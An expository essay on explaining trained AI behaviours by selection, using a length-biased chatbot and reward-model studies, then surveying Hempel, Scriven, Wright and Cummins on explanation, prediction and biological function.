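# Explaining trained AI behaviours by selection without predicting them

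## What it means to explain a behaviour by selection

A selection explanation accounts for a trait or behaviour by citing a process that kept or strengthened it because of its effects. Biologists explain the long legs of wolves by saying that wolves with longer legs caught more prey and left more cubs. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) similarly explain much of what trained systems do by saying that training rewarded it. They often give this explanation only after the system has shown the behaviour, and philosophers of science were debating such after-the-fact explanations long before chatbots existed.

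Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the choices of paid raters, who see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The raters are conscientious, but when two answers are about equally good, they pick the longer one slightly more often, say 55 times in 100. Nobody asked them to do this, and nobody notices. The trained chatbot writes four paragraphs when asked for a library's opening hours. Someone then goes back through the ratings, finds the preference for length, and says the chatbot rambles because the raters liked long answers.

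That is an after-the-fact explanation, meaning only that she found it once she knew the behaviour, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. There are three separate ways to doubt it, even though it sounds right, and they are easy to confuse.

The philosopher Carl Hempel took the strict view that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, which is known as the symmetry thesis. Suppose someone had studied the same ratings a week before training. She would have found the tilt towards length, and with some patience she might have found others, such as a tilt towards bulleted lists or a confident tone. To predict the rambling, she would have had to know which of these tilts training would magnify, and by how much. If she could not have known, the explanation may be hollow, or explaining and predicting may be different tasks.

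Even if selection did take place, we can still ask whether it explains why the trait is there, and in whom. The ratings explain why long answers won out over short ones, but they do not obviously explain why the chatbot could write a long answer at all. Biology has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two views. On one, selection only eliminates, and mutation supplies anything new. On the other, selection spreads the early steps and so makes probable some combinations that would otherwise almost never arise. Philosophers also disagree over whether selection explains why this particular wolf has long legs or only why long legs are common among wolves. The question "in whom" is harder even to ask about a chatbot, since there is one network and no obvious population.

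Is AI training a kind of selection? The raters chose among answers, as a breeder chooses among dogs, but the answers had no offspring. Training then changed the network that wrote them. Whether this difference from breeding matters depends on what selection requires and what training does.

### The conditions for natural selection

Biologists usually reduce Darwin's argument to three conditions, most often in wordings that go back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) collects the standard versions. The conditions are that members of a population differ in some trait (variation), that offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble unrelated individuals (inheritance), and that individuals with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of offspring (difference in fitness).

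The wolves are Darwin's own example, and a little arithmetic shows how much a small edge can do. Suppose that a tenth of the wolves have long legs, that cubs take exactly after their parents, and that long-legged wolves leave 10 per cent more cubs than the rest. If $p$ is the long-legged share in one generation, the share in the next is

$$p' = \frac{1.1\,p}{1.1\,p + (1-p)}.$$

After one generation the share rises from 10 per cent to just under 11. After 23 generations it is about half, and after 46 it is about 90 per cent. This growth requires inheritance. If leg length depended only on what a cub ate, the best hunters' cubs would have ordinary legs, and each generation would start with the same share as the last. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which a disease kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he is inclined to treat culling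 alone as only part of natural selection.

The conditions mention no genes or cells, so people have tried to apply them to other things, including cultural change. Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to be random. Selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, though he allows that selection may then explain less.

Many see it as a strength of the theory that if you find the conditions in a population, you can predict what change will follow, other things being equal. But you need to know the fitness differences beforehand. If the only evidence that long legs help is that long-legged wolves left more cubs, then using their fitness to explain those same cubs is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that biologists avoid this by estimating fitness over one period and applying the estimate to a later one.

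A trait can also spread because it is tied to something selected, rather than because of its own effects. Such a trait is called a byproduct. If whatever lengthened the legs also lightened the coat, pale coats would become common at the same rate as long legs, even though they didn't help catch deer.

### How a language model is made

The chatbot runs on a language model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights start out random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

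Pretraining comes first. The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the network was:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token}).$$

If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; at one in a hundred it is about 4.6. To bring the loss down, the program uses gradient descent. It works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

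$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. All the weights move together, and then the program takes more text and does it again, over and over.

The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. It may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what usually follows one in its training data (*What Broke &amp; Why*, 2026). Developers therefore run the same next-token training on examples of instructions paired with good responses, a stage usually called supervised fine-tuning (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

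Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers of its own, something scores them, and the training program shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the reward. For mathematics or code a program can often assign it, by checking the result or running tests. For helpfulness or tone developers need human judgement, and people cannot read and score every answer that training generates. So developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate the raters' choices. A common formula ties its scores to those choices:

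$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R(A)$ is the score of answer A. For the invented raters, 55 choices in 100 come out as a score difference of 0.2 in favour of the longer answer. That is not much. But reinforcement learning raises the score by whatever route is open, and writing more is one of the easier things for a language model to do. Developers usually add a brake, subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

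This tendency of a training process to strengthen whatever lowers its loss or raises its reward is what "training pressure" means.

### The long-winded chatbot, measured

The invented case has real counterparts. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small open model with reinforcement learning on three preference datasets. They also repeated the training on "balanced" data, made by removing pairs of answers until the longer answer was preferred about half the time.

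| Preference data | Who or what chose | Longer answer preferred | Average length before training | After training | After training on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human raters | 55.7% | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | not reported |
| Stack | upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 148 tokens |
| RLCD | automatically generated labels | 63.1% | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 82 tokens |

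In the WebGPT row, which closely matches the invented case, human raters slightly preferred longer answers, and the model's answers more than doubled in length with training. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, about 2 per cent of the gain in the reward model's score remained, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

The size of the tilt was a poor guide to how much the answers grew, however. The weakest preference for length went with the largest growth, partly because the Stack answers were already close to the length limit. Balancing the data to remove the tilt stopped the lengthening on Stack, and the answers ended up shorter than they had started, which is good evidence that the preferences had caused the lengthening there. On RLCD, the answers still grew after balancing, and the reward model still favoured length,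 although the data no longer did overall. Singhal and colleagues suspect that reward models rely too heavily on a small set of easily learned examples in which the longer answer wins. So "the raters liked long answers" can be a fair explanation in one training run and leave out something important in another.

It is also unclear whether the raters liked length itself. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer. If the raters chose answers for their detail, the extra length was a byproduct.

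Developers have since tried to remove the bias, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and varied how wordy the right one was. Length affected the scores of all five models. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, had overcorrected and could score a short wrong answer above a long right one. The study tested reward models, not finished chatbots, but anyone who predicted the bias from "people like long answers" would have got its direction wrong for several of the newer models.

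### Why a behaviour is present and how the network produces it

The explanation so far covers how the chatbot came to ramble, but not what happens inside the network when the chatbot has given the library's opening hours and starts another paragraph anyway. That needs a different kind of explanation, one that identifies the parts of the network involved and shows how they interact.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a good example of such an explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. Tracing the activity inside the model, they found a pattern associated with Texas between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed that pattern and switched on one associated with California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model takes a two-step route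 at least in part, though they also found signs of a shortcut running alongside it. (They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.) These findings don't explain why training left the model with both routes.

Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that examining the learning objective will not reveal how a model does what it does. Pretraining rewarded good prediction of the next token whether the model memorised a sentence or worked something out, so the objective cannot show which it did.

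Most research on the insides of language models studies how they work. Naomi Saphra, a researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), wants more attention to why they work that way, and she borrows her argument from evolutionary biology. In networks that classify images, some units respond strongly only to one class, such as cats. When researchers intervened during training to stop such units from forming, performance improved, so a unit's strong response to one class doesn't show that the network needs it. Saphra suggests that such a unit may be vestigial, meaning that it developed early in training and no longer matters to how the finished network works. Researchers who study only the finished network could easily miss this.

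Philosophers of biology have a related dispute over the word "function". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes two readings, in which a part's function explains either why the part is present or what it contributes to the system it belongs to.

In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen divided the explanation of animal behaviour more finely, into four questions: what a behaviour is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it, and how it develops during an animal's life. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these questions to AI, placing training data under development and the incentives that shaped which kinds of model came to dominate under evolution. Under that scheme, the raters' preference for long answers is part of the chatbot's development, whereas explaining the rambling by selection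 treats the same ratings as part of its evolution.

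## 1948–1965: Hempel's tie between explanation and prediction, and Scriven's reply

Hempel required that an explanation could have served as a prediction because he took an explanation to be an argument with the event as its conclusion, and an argument is as good before the event as after it. He published this view with Paul Oppenheim in 1948 and was still defending much of it in 1965. By then he had spent a decade at Princeton, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, his approach dominated the philosophy of science.

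### Explanation as deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the tube expands, leaving more room for the mercury. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands much more than the glass did, so the column rises.

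Written out as an argument, the explanation looks like this:

- The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and someone puts it in hot water.
- Glass and mercury expand when they get hotter, mercury more than glass, and glass conducts heat poorly.
- Therefore the mercury first drops and then rises.

The general pattern is

$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_r}{E}$$

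where the $C$s describe particular conditions, the $L$s are general laws, and $E$ describes the event. Hempel called this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" coming from the Greek word for law. He and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. $E$ must follow logically from the premises, the premises must include at least one law that the deduction needs, observation or experiment must be able to test them, and they must be true.

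If you knew all the premises a minute before anyone touched the thermometer, you could use the same deduction to predict what the mercury would do. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction differ only in what we start with. We explain when we know the event and look for the premises, and we predict when we have the premises and derive the event before it happens. On this view, called the symmetry thesis, an explanation is fully adequate only if we could have used it to predict the event, given its premises in time.

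Hempel and Oppenheim knew that everyday explanations rarely meet this standard. People say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed, but plenty of cars have blowouts and stay upright, so nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. Hempel and Oppenheim called such explanations incomplete. Sometimes we could easily supply what is missing, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea. They were more doubtful about critics' attempts to trace an artist's peculiarities to a neurosis, and thought these might at best point to a correlation worth looking into.

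In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel allowed a looser kind of argument for the many laws that hold only most of the time. If a patient with a severe streptococcal infection recovers after large doses of penicillin, we can explain the recovery by saying that nearly all such patients recover when they get the drug. The premises make the recovery very likely but don't guarantee it. Hempel still insisted that any acceptable explanation of an event must give us good grounds for expecting it.

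### Hempel's schema for functions

Biologists often explain an organ by what it does, for instance by saying that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. In *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959), Hempel restated this kind of explanation as an argument and asked whether it could explain why the heart is there. Cummins later rejected Hempel's argument in *Functional Analysis*, arguing that describing an organ's function is not meant to explain why the organ is there.

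| Line | Hempel's schema | The heart |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | At a given time, system *s* works adequately in circumstances *c*. | This animal is alive and well in its usual surroundings. |
| (b) | *s* works adequately in *c* only if condition *n* holds. | Such an animal stays well only if its blood circulates. |
| (c) | If *s* had trait *i*, condition *n* would hold as a result. | If the animal had a beating heart, its blood would circulate. |
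| (d) | So *s* has trait *i* at that time. | So the animal has a beating heart. |

Lines (a) and (b) establish that the blood is circulating. But under line (c), a heart is only sufficient for circulation, so it doesn't follow that there is a heart. Similarly, rain would make a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a burst pipe would also wet it. An artificial pump could also keep the blood moving. Hempel called such substitutes functional equivalents.

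Changing line (c) to say that the blood would circulate *only* if the animal had a beating heart makes the argument valid, but the new premise is false, since a patient on a heart-lung machine has circulating blood while his heart is still. Social scientists had the same problem. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski claimed that magic met a need that nothing else in the societies he described could meet. To explain why magic was present this way, he would have had to rule out every other practice that might have met the need, which is much harder than showing that magic was useful.

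We could restrict the repaired premise to wild animals, which have no access to surgeons, but it would help explain why they have hearts only if we had some independent reason why no other kind of pump could have developed. Perhaps only a heart could pump their blood, yet we believe this largely because we have looked inside wild vertebrates and found hearts, which is the fact we wanted to explain.

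Hempel allowed a weaker conclusion. If an animal's blood is circulating, then the animal has at least one of the items that would each be enough to make it circulate in these circumstances. This does tell us something, but only that the animal has some means of moving its blood.

In his 1965 book Hempel found a similar gap in one of Freud's explanations. Freud had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes in September. He had few patients, one had written to say that she would arrive on 20 October, and he attributed the slip to a wish that she were already there. Hempel pointed out that even if we grant a law that such slips express the writer's wishes, it follows only that Freud would make some slip expressing this wish, not that he would write that date in that place. Hempel called this a partial explanation. An appeal to function is partial in much the same way, because it puts the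 heart in a class of things that would do the job but doesn't explain why the animal has a heart rather than one of the others.

The schema is also hard to use for prediction because line (a) assumes that the animal is doing well at the time in question, which we can check today but not for next year. To infer that an animal will have what it needs, we would have to know that animals of its kind regulate themselves, and within what limits. Hempel thought that functional analysis was most useful as a guide to research on such questions. If you suspect that a system regulates itself, you can ask what it needs to keep going and then look for what supplies it. *What Functions Explain* (2000) treats this use as uncontroversial and gives the example of a biologist who knows that a cell must convert energy and so looks for a structure that does it.

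Hempel's logical point holds even if we reject the rest of his model. Usefulness alone cannot explain why an animal has one trait rather than another that would have served equally well. The point also applies to explanations that don't try to deduce an organ's presence from laws. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that explanations citing a trait's history of selection have the same problem.

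### Scriven's counterexamples

In 1959, the philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the symmetry thesis, using evolutionary biology as his main case. He concluded that the job of evolutionary biologists is to explain, not to predict. Stephen Toulmin soon made a similar point. He observed that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, yet competent scientists thought the theory explained a great deal.

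An invented example shows why this is persuasive. A flood covers a low island and drowns most of the small mammals, but those that can swim survive. A biologist who visits the next year finds that almost all the small mammals there can swim, and explains this by the flood. Nobody could have predicted this the year before without foreseeing the flood. If the island had burned instead, the ability to swim might have made little difference. The biologist's explanation doesn't seem any worse because the outcome couldn't be predicted without foreseeing the flood.

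Scriven's best-known example is paresis, a brain disease that some people develop long after catching syphilis. Nothing else causes it, but only a small percentage of people with syphilis ever get it. If you know only that a patient has syphilis, you should predict that he will not develop paresis. But if he does develop it, Scriven argued, his syphilis explains it. This is a stronger challenge than the flood, because a doctor who knew about the syphilis beforehand and reasoned sensibly from it would have made the wrong prediction.

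Scriven also used cases in which we learn part of the explanation only from the event itself. Suppose a bridge collapses, and engineers find signs of metal fatigue and rule out excessive load and external damage. They conclude that fatigue was the cause, but they know it was severe enough to bring the bridge down only because the bridge fell. Likewise, we may have known that a man was jealous of his wife, but not that he was jealous enough to kill her until he did so.

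Scriven also objected to Hempel's insistence on laws. If you knock a table with your knee and spill ink on the carpet, you know exactly why the carpet is stained. A caveman could give the same explanation with the same certainty, though neither of you could state an exceptionless law about knees, tables and ink.

### What Hempel defended in 1965

Hempel answered these objections by splitting the symmetry thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction could have served as an explanation.

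There were good reasons to be cautious about treating predictions as explanations. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early symptom of measles. A doctor who sees them can confidently predict a fever, but the spots don't explain the fever. Hempel didn't regard this example as decisive, because he suspected that the connection between the spots and the fever might not be a true law. Injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the rest of the disease.

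His own earlier work contains a harder case. Hempel, in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), describes a flagpole that fills an angle of 45 degrees when you look at it from the ground 80 feet away. The geometry gives

$$\text{height} = 80 \times \tan 45^\circ = 80 \text{ feet}.$$

The facts are true, the geometrical laws hold, and the deduction is valid, but the angle does not explain why the pole is 80 feet high. To explain the height, we would have to ask the people who put the pole up. Hempel agreed that nobody would ordinarily accept the deduction as an explanation, but he could find no clear rule for excluding it. The example still seems to meet every condition of his model without explaining anything, so the conditions are not enough for an explanation.

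Hempel replied to the stained-carpet example that anyone who says "because" is claiming that causes of that kind regularly have effects of that kind, even if he can't state the regularity. Otherwise he has only told us that one thing happened and then another. The caveman might assume that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, and so wrongly expect mercury to stain a rug. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that physics has nothing to add, but a less convincing defence of the deductive model. Hempel's carpet explanation relies on laws that he says we could gradually fill in, and people were surely explaining stains before anyone had done so.

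Hempel had a better reply to the examples of the bridge and the jealous husband. He pointed out that the symmetry thesis is conditional. It requires only that we could have used the explanation to predict the event *if* we had known its premises beforehand. If we had known how badly the metal had weakened, we could have predicted the collapse. This is true even though we didn't know, perhaps because nobody had the instruments to find out.

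Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of its premises. For example, astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by saying that hydrogen, helium and other elements in its atmosphere absorb light at those wavelengths. The dark lines may be their only evidence that the star contains those elements. Hempel denied that this is circular. It would be if the astronomers used the explanation to prove that the lines exist, but they already know that and want to know why.

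He admitted that such explanations can rest on weak evidence. The one about the star is well supported because physicists have independent reason to think that those lines appear only when those elements are present. Someone who explained a murder by intense jealousy, without considering money or fear as a motive, would have much weaker support.

Hempel saves the conditional claim in his reply, but he also concedes the most important point about after-the-fact explanations. Scriven was right that an explanation can be sound even though nobody was in a position to predict the event.

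The same reply applies to the flood. If we had included the flood and which animals could swim in the premises, we could have predicted roughly which animals would survive. Hempel noted that even astronomers need premises of this kind. When they predict where Mars will be next year, they assume that no unexpected comet will hit it. The lack of a premise about the weather is therefore not a special failing of evolutionary biology.

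In reply to Toulmin's broader argument, Hempel distinguished the story of evolution from the theory of how it works. The story describes how dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but it does not explain either event. Hempel thought the theory of mutation and natural selection did not explain why the various dinosaurs appeared. It might help to explain why they died out, but only with many further assumptions about their bodies, surroundings and competitors. If those assumptions were specific enough to make extinction probable, they could also have supported a prediction. He thought people overestimated how much of the detail the theory could explain, and his point is a useful check on explanations that cite natural selection without giving further detail.

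### Explaining what was unlikely

Paresis was a more difficult case because the premise, that the patient had syphilis, was available but supported predicting that he would not develop paresis. Hempel denied that syphilis by itself explains paresis. He said that a man can win the Irish sweepstakes only if he buys a ticket, but nobody would explain his win by pointing out that he had bought one.

The lottery comparison works only if we are asking why one man with syphilis developed paresis and another with syphilis didn't. Syphilis cannot explain that difference, because both men had it. But it can explain why a man with syphilis developed paresis when a man without it didn't, just as buying a ticket explains why the winner won rather than his neighbour, who never bought one. A doctor who asks why a patient has lost his mind may well want to compare him with healthy people, and then "he had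 syphilis" is a good answer.

Hempel also offered a way to complete such explanations. Strong ultraviolet light gives some people skin cancer, but most people exposed to it never get the disease. Suppose some people are especially sensitive to radiation. If a man gets cancer after heavy exposure, his cancer is evidence that he was sensitive, and the exposure and the sensitivity together explain it. If doctors later found an independent test for sensitivity, they could use the same premises to predict the disease. This is reasonable when we have reason to suspect a hidden factor. But Hempel needed a hidden factor in every case where an unlikely event has an explanation, and there may not always be one.

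Take radon, one of his own examples of a statistical law. Its half-life is 3.82 days, or about 92 hours, so the chance that a given atom will decay in the next hour is

$$1 - 2^{-1/92} \approx 0.0075,$$

which is less than 1 per cent. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, there is no hidden difference between the atom that decays and its neighbour that doesn't. Hempel's requirement would then let us explain why the neighbour survived the hour, since survival was very likely, but not why the first atom decayed. Yet we know just as much about one atom as about the other, and the same theory covers both. Norwood Russell Hanson had already argued in 1959 that quantum mechanics explains single events that it does not allow us to predict.

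Richard Jeffrey turned this into a general argument in 1969. He argued that we understand the outcome of a chance process by understanding the process and the probability it gives each result. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads is easier to predict than tails, but we understand both results equally well because the same process produces them.

Wesley Salmon reached a similar conclusion by asking which facts make a difference to the probability. Syphilis raises the chance of paresis from zero to something small, so it is relevant even though paresis remains unlikely. He also showed that a high probability is not enough to explain an outcome. A man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills make no difference. Looking back on the dispute, Salmon described two basic ideas of explanation, Hempel's centred on inference and Scriven's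 centred on causes.

An explanation that fits either outcome can still be tested. Even if the law of decay explains both why one atom decayed and why another didn't, it could be wrong about how often atoms decay. A physicist who watches a million radon atoms for an hour should see about 7,500 of them decay, and if she sees 20,000, something is wrong with the theory or the experiment. We can therefore explain an unlikely event that we couldn't have predicted, provided that the probabilities in the explanation can be tested on other cases. Jeffrey and Salmon are right to reject Hempel's demand that every explanation make its event likely.

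### Prediction as a test of explanations

By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis, and for the next forty years they paid little attention to prediction when they wrote about explanation. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas argued that they had overreacted. Hempel and Oppenheim had written in 1948 that explanation is important because of its predictive force, which lets us anticipate new events and to some extent control them. Douglas found that Hempel cut the paragraph containing this claim when he reprinted the article in 1965.

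Douglas thinks the symmetry thesis was too strict because it required an explanation to predict the very event it explained. She asks instead that an explanation lead to further predictions that we can check. We need this check because feeling that we understand something is poor evidence that we do. Douglas draws on J. D. Trout, who argued that hindsight and overconfidence can produce that feeling on their own. Once we know how things turned out, we easily settle on a story that we would never have thought of beforehand.

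For Douglas, a prediction is any claim about something that the person making it doesn't yet know, even if it isn't about the future, so a biologist can predict which fossils she will find in rocks of a certain age. This is one of her answers to Scriven. Evolutionary theory implies that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and it implies a good deal about how similar the genes of different species should be, even if it doesn't imply which species will appear next. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots either implies nothing further that we could check or implies things that turn out to be false.

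The explanation of paresis by syphilis easily passes her test. If syphilis causes paresis, the brains of people who died of paresis should show signs of the infection, and in 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the bacterium that causes syphilis in a number of such brains. This was good evidence for the explanation, even though it did not enable anyone to say which patients with syphilis would develop paresis.

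Douglas's proposal works better as a test of whether we should believe an explanation than as an account of what makes it true. The flood may have killed the island's other mammals without leaving any trace that anyone could now find. The biologist's explanation would then be correct, but she would have little evidence to offer a colleague who blamed an epidemic. Douglas also recognises that rival explanations sometimes lead to the same predictions, and she tells scientists to look for predictions that differ. For example, both the flood and the epidemic would leave dead animals, but only the flood would bury them in silt.

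## 1973–2002: whether a trait's function explains why it is there

Hempel could not deduce the heart from the need for circulation, because some other pump would have done the job as well. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave up on the deduction. In an article called "Functions" he proposed that when we call Z the function of X, we are making two claims:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

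Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood gets pumped because hearts are there. Hearts also thump, but they aren't there because they thump, so thumping is not their function. The second claim, that the function results from the thing being there, excludes whatever merely got it into place. Oxygen is in the blood because it combines with haemoglobin, but that is how it got there. Its function in the blood is to help release energy.

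Wright's "because" refers to a causal history. Suppose a man props his back door open with a brick he has to hand. The brick is there because it holds the door, even though a flat iron would have held it equally well. Similarly, today's vertebrates have hearts because hearts kept their ancestors alive long enough to breed, and the offspring inherited them. This explanation doesn't require the heart to be the only thing that could have moved blood. An artificial pump could have done so too, but it was not an alternative in this history because no animal was born with one.

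This improves on Hempel's schema, although functional equivalents still pose a problem. If another organ would have served vertebrates just as well, the history explains why they lack it only if we add that it never arose, or that it arose and died out by chance. But that is an ordinary gap in our knowledge of the past, whereas Hempel's argument was invalid no matter how much anyone knew.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with changing the direction of the debate, and regards much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea. It needed refining because Wright left the word "because" to ordinary usage. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a scientist whose apparatus has a leaking gas hose. The gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and his collapse is a consequence of the leak, so both of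 Wright's claims hold. Yet nobody would say that the function of the leak is to knock out scientists. To exclude such cases, Wright needed to say which kinds of history count. Cummins had already argued that natural selection, the obvious candidate, would not help.

### Cummins's case against explaining presence by function

Cummins claimed in 1975 that nearly everyone who wrote about functions had assumed without argument that scientists name an item's function to explain why the item is there.

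Cummins began with Ernest Nagel, who had tried to make Hempel's deduction work by treating the item as necessary. Nagel argued that plants photosynthesise, that they cannot do so without chlorophyll, and that they therefore have chlorophyll. Cummins replied that the function of your left kidney is to remove waste from your blood, but you would normally manage without it because the right one can do the work alone. So nobody can deduce from your clean blood that you have a left kidney.

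Even a valid deduction would not have satisfied Cummins, since it might explain no more than the deduction about Hempel's flagpole did. Chlorophyll makes photosynthesis possible, so photosynthesis comes too late to have put the chlorophyll there. He thought that philosophers had misread a good inference by taking photosynthesis to explain the chlorophyll. When we see a plant photosynthesising, we infer that it contains chlorophyll, because chlorophyll is the best explanation of photosynthesis.

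Cummins made an exception for things that people make. "Because it casts a shadow that tells the time" is a good answer to why a sundial has an upright rod, since it gives the maker's reason for putting it there. (Strictly, the maker put it there because he believed it would cast such a shadow, and he would have done so even if he had been wrong.) But suppose nobody made the sundial. An ancient building collapsed, and a splinter of stone lodged upright in a mosaic floor. Local people have used it to tell the time for centuries, so it does have that function, but it isn't there because it casts a shadow. Cummins thought hearts were like the splinter, since no one put them there for a reason.

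Cummins was right that the pumping your heart does today did not cause it to form before you were born. But McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replied that Wright's formula can be read as a claim about hearts in general, and the pumping of earlier hearts did help to produce yours. McClamrock made a similar point about another of Cummins's examples, a hollow in a rock that holds holy water. A glacier made the hollow, so holding water doesn't explain its shape, but it does help explain why the rock is used in the ritual.

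McClamrock's reply depends on natural selection to connect the earlier hearts with yours. Cummins had anticipated this reply and argued against it in his paper.

### The contractile vacuole

Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small bladder that fills with water and squeezes it out. In fresh water, water constantly seeps into the cell, which would burst without the vacuole. Cummins rejected the seemingly obvious explanation that these organisms have the vacuole because it expels water, and those that expelled water survived and multiplied. He called this a misunderstanding of evolutionary theory and gave two arguments.

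He pointed out that some marine protozoans also have contractile vacuoles. Sea water tends to draw water out of these protozoans, which is the opposite of the problem freshwater protozoans face, so the vacuole cannot serve the same function in both. Yet the explanation for why they have it is almost certainly the same. He concluded that whatever puts vacuoles into protozoans does not depend at all on what vacuoles do.

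The conclusion doesn't follow. If the marine species descend from freshwater ancestors, both groups may have inherited the vacuole from cells that it saved from bursting. The explanation would be the same for both, as Cummins said, and it would cite what the vacuole did. His example does show that we cannot explain a trait's presence by its *current* usefulness, but someone who appeals to selection doesn't need to. We would have to know the ancestry of these species to say whether they inherited the vacuole this way. If it first appeared in the sea and did something else there, the usual explanation, that it kept cells from bursting, would be wrong.

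Cummins's other argument is that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". A plan here is the genetic plan a cell inherits, and the cell has a vacuole if its plan specifies one. Mutations alter plans regardless of what the altered structure will be good for. If an alteration helps, more cells will inherit the plan, but their success doesn't change what the plan contains.

Suppose there are 1,000 cells in a pond and only 10 have a vacuole. The other 990 burst, and the ten survivors divide until there are 1,000 cells again. The share with a vacuole has gone from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, but no cell has acquired a vacuole it previously lacked. Each got its vacuole by inheriting a plan from the cell it came from. Cummins said that selection explains why cells of the sort that have vacuoles exist, but not why these cells have vacuoles.

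McClamrock thought that Cummins had in effect conceded that a trait's function helps explain why it is there. If the vacuoles had not expelled water, the ten cells would have burst along with the rest, and there would be no vacuoles in the pond. So there are vacuoles now partly because earlier ones expelled water. Selection doesn't explain how the first vacuole arose, since it arose by mutation, but an explanation can leave out one cause and still give another.

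McClamrock is clearly right to reject the charge that function is causally irrelevant. A biologist who asks why the cells in a pond have vacuoles would normally be satisfied to hear that all the cells without them burst. Cummins's argument still has some force only if the biologist is asking why one particular cell has a vacuole.

### Functions as contributions to a capacity

Cummins thought functions instead explained how a system does what it does. To explain a complicated capacity, we break it down into simpler capacities of the system's parts and show how they combine. A part's function is whatever it contributes in that explanation. He compared this to an assembly line, where a worker can do many things, but his function is the task we mention when we explain how the line makes its product. Philosophers now call this kind of function a causal-role function.

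The freshwater cell keeps a steady size through several parts working together, none of which could do it alone. Its outer membrane has to let oxygen in and waste out, so it also lets water in. Fine tubes inside the cell collect the water and carry it to the bladder, which empties through a pore to the outside when it is full.

We can also check whether the parts work well enough to keep the cell from swelling. Suppose enough water enters to double the cell's volume in half an hour, and the bladder holds a sixtieth of that volume. The bladder then has to empty 60 times in 30 minutes, or once every 30 seconds. If we saw under a microscope that it emptied only once a minute and the cell still didn't swell, we would know that the explanation had left something out, even if we knew nothing about the cell's ancestors.

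On this account, a function always depends on which capacity we want to explain. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how blood carries oxygen around the body. If the sound of your heartbeat helped to soothe you, the heart would function as a noise-maker in an explanation of that. This can look too permissive, because the noises of the circulatory system's parts combine into one, and we could "explain" the body's capacity to hum by its parts' capacities to hum. Cummins replied that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the parts' organisation explains most of the whole's capacity. He accepted that this is a matter of degree.

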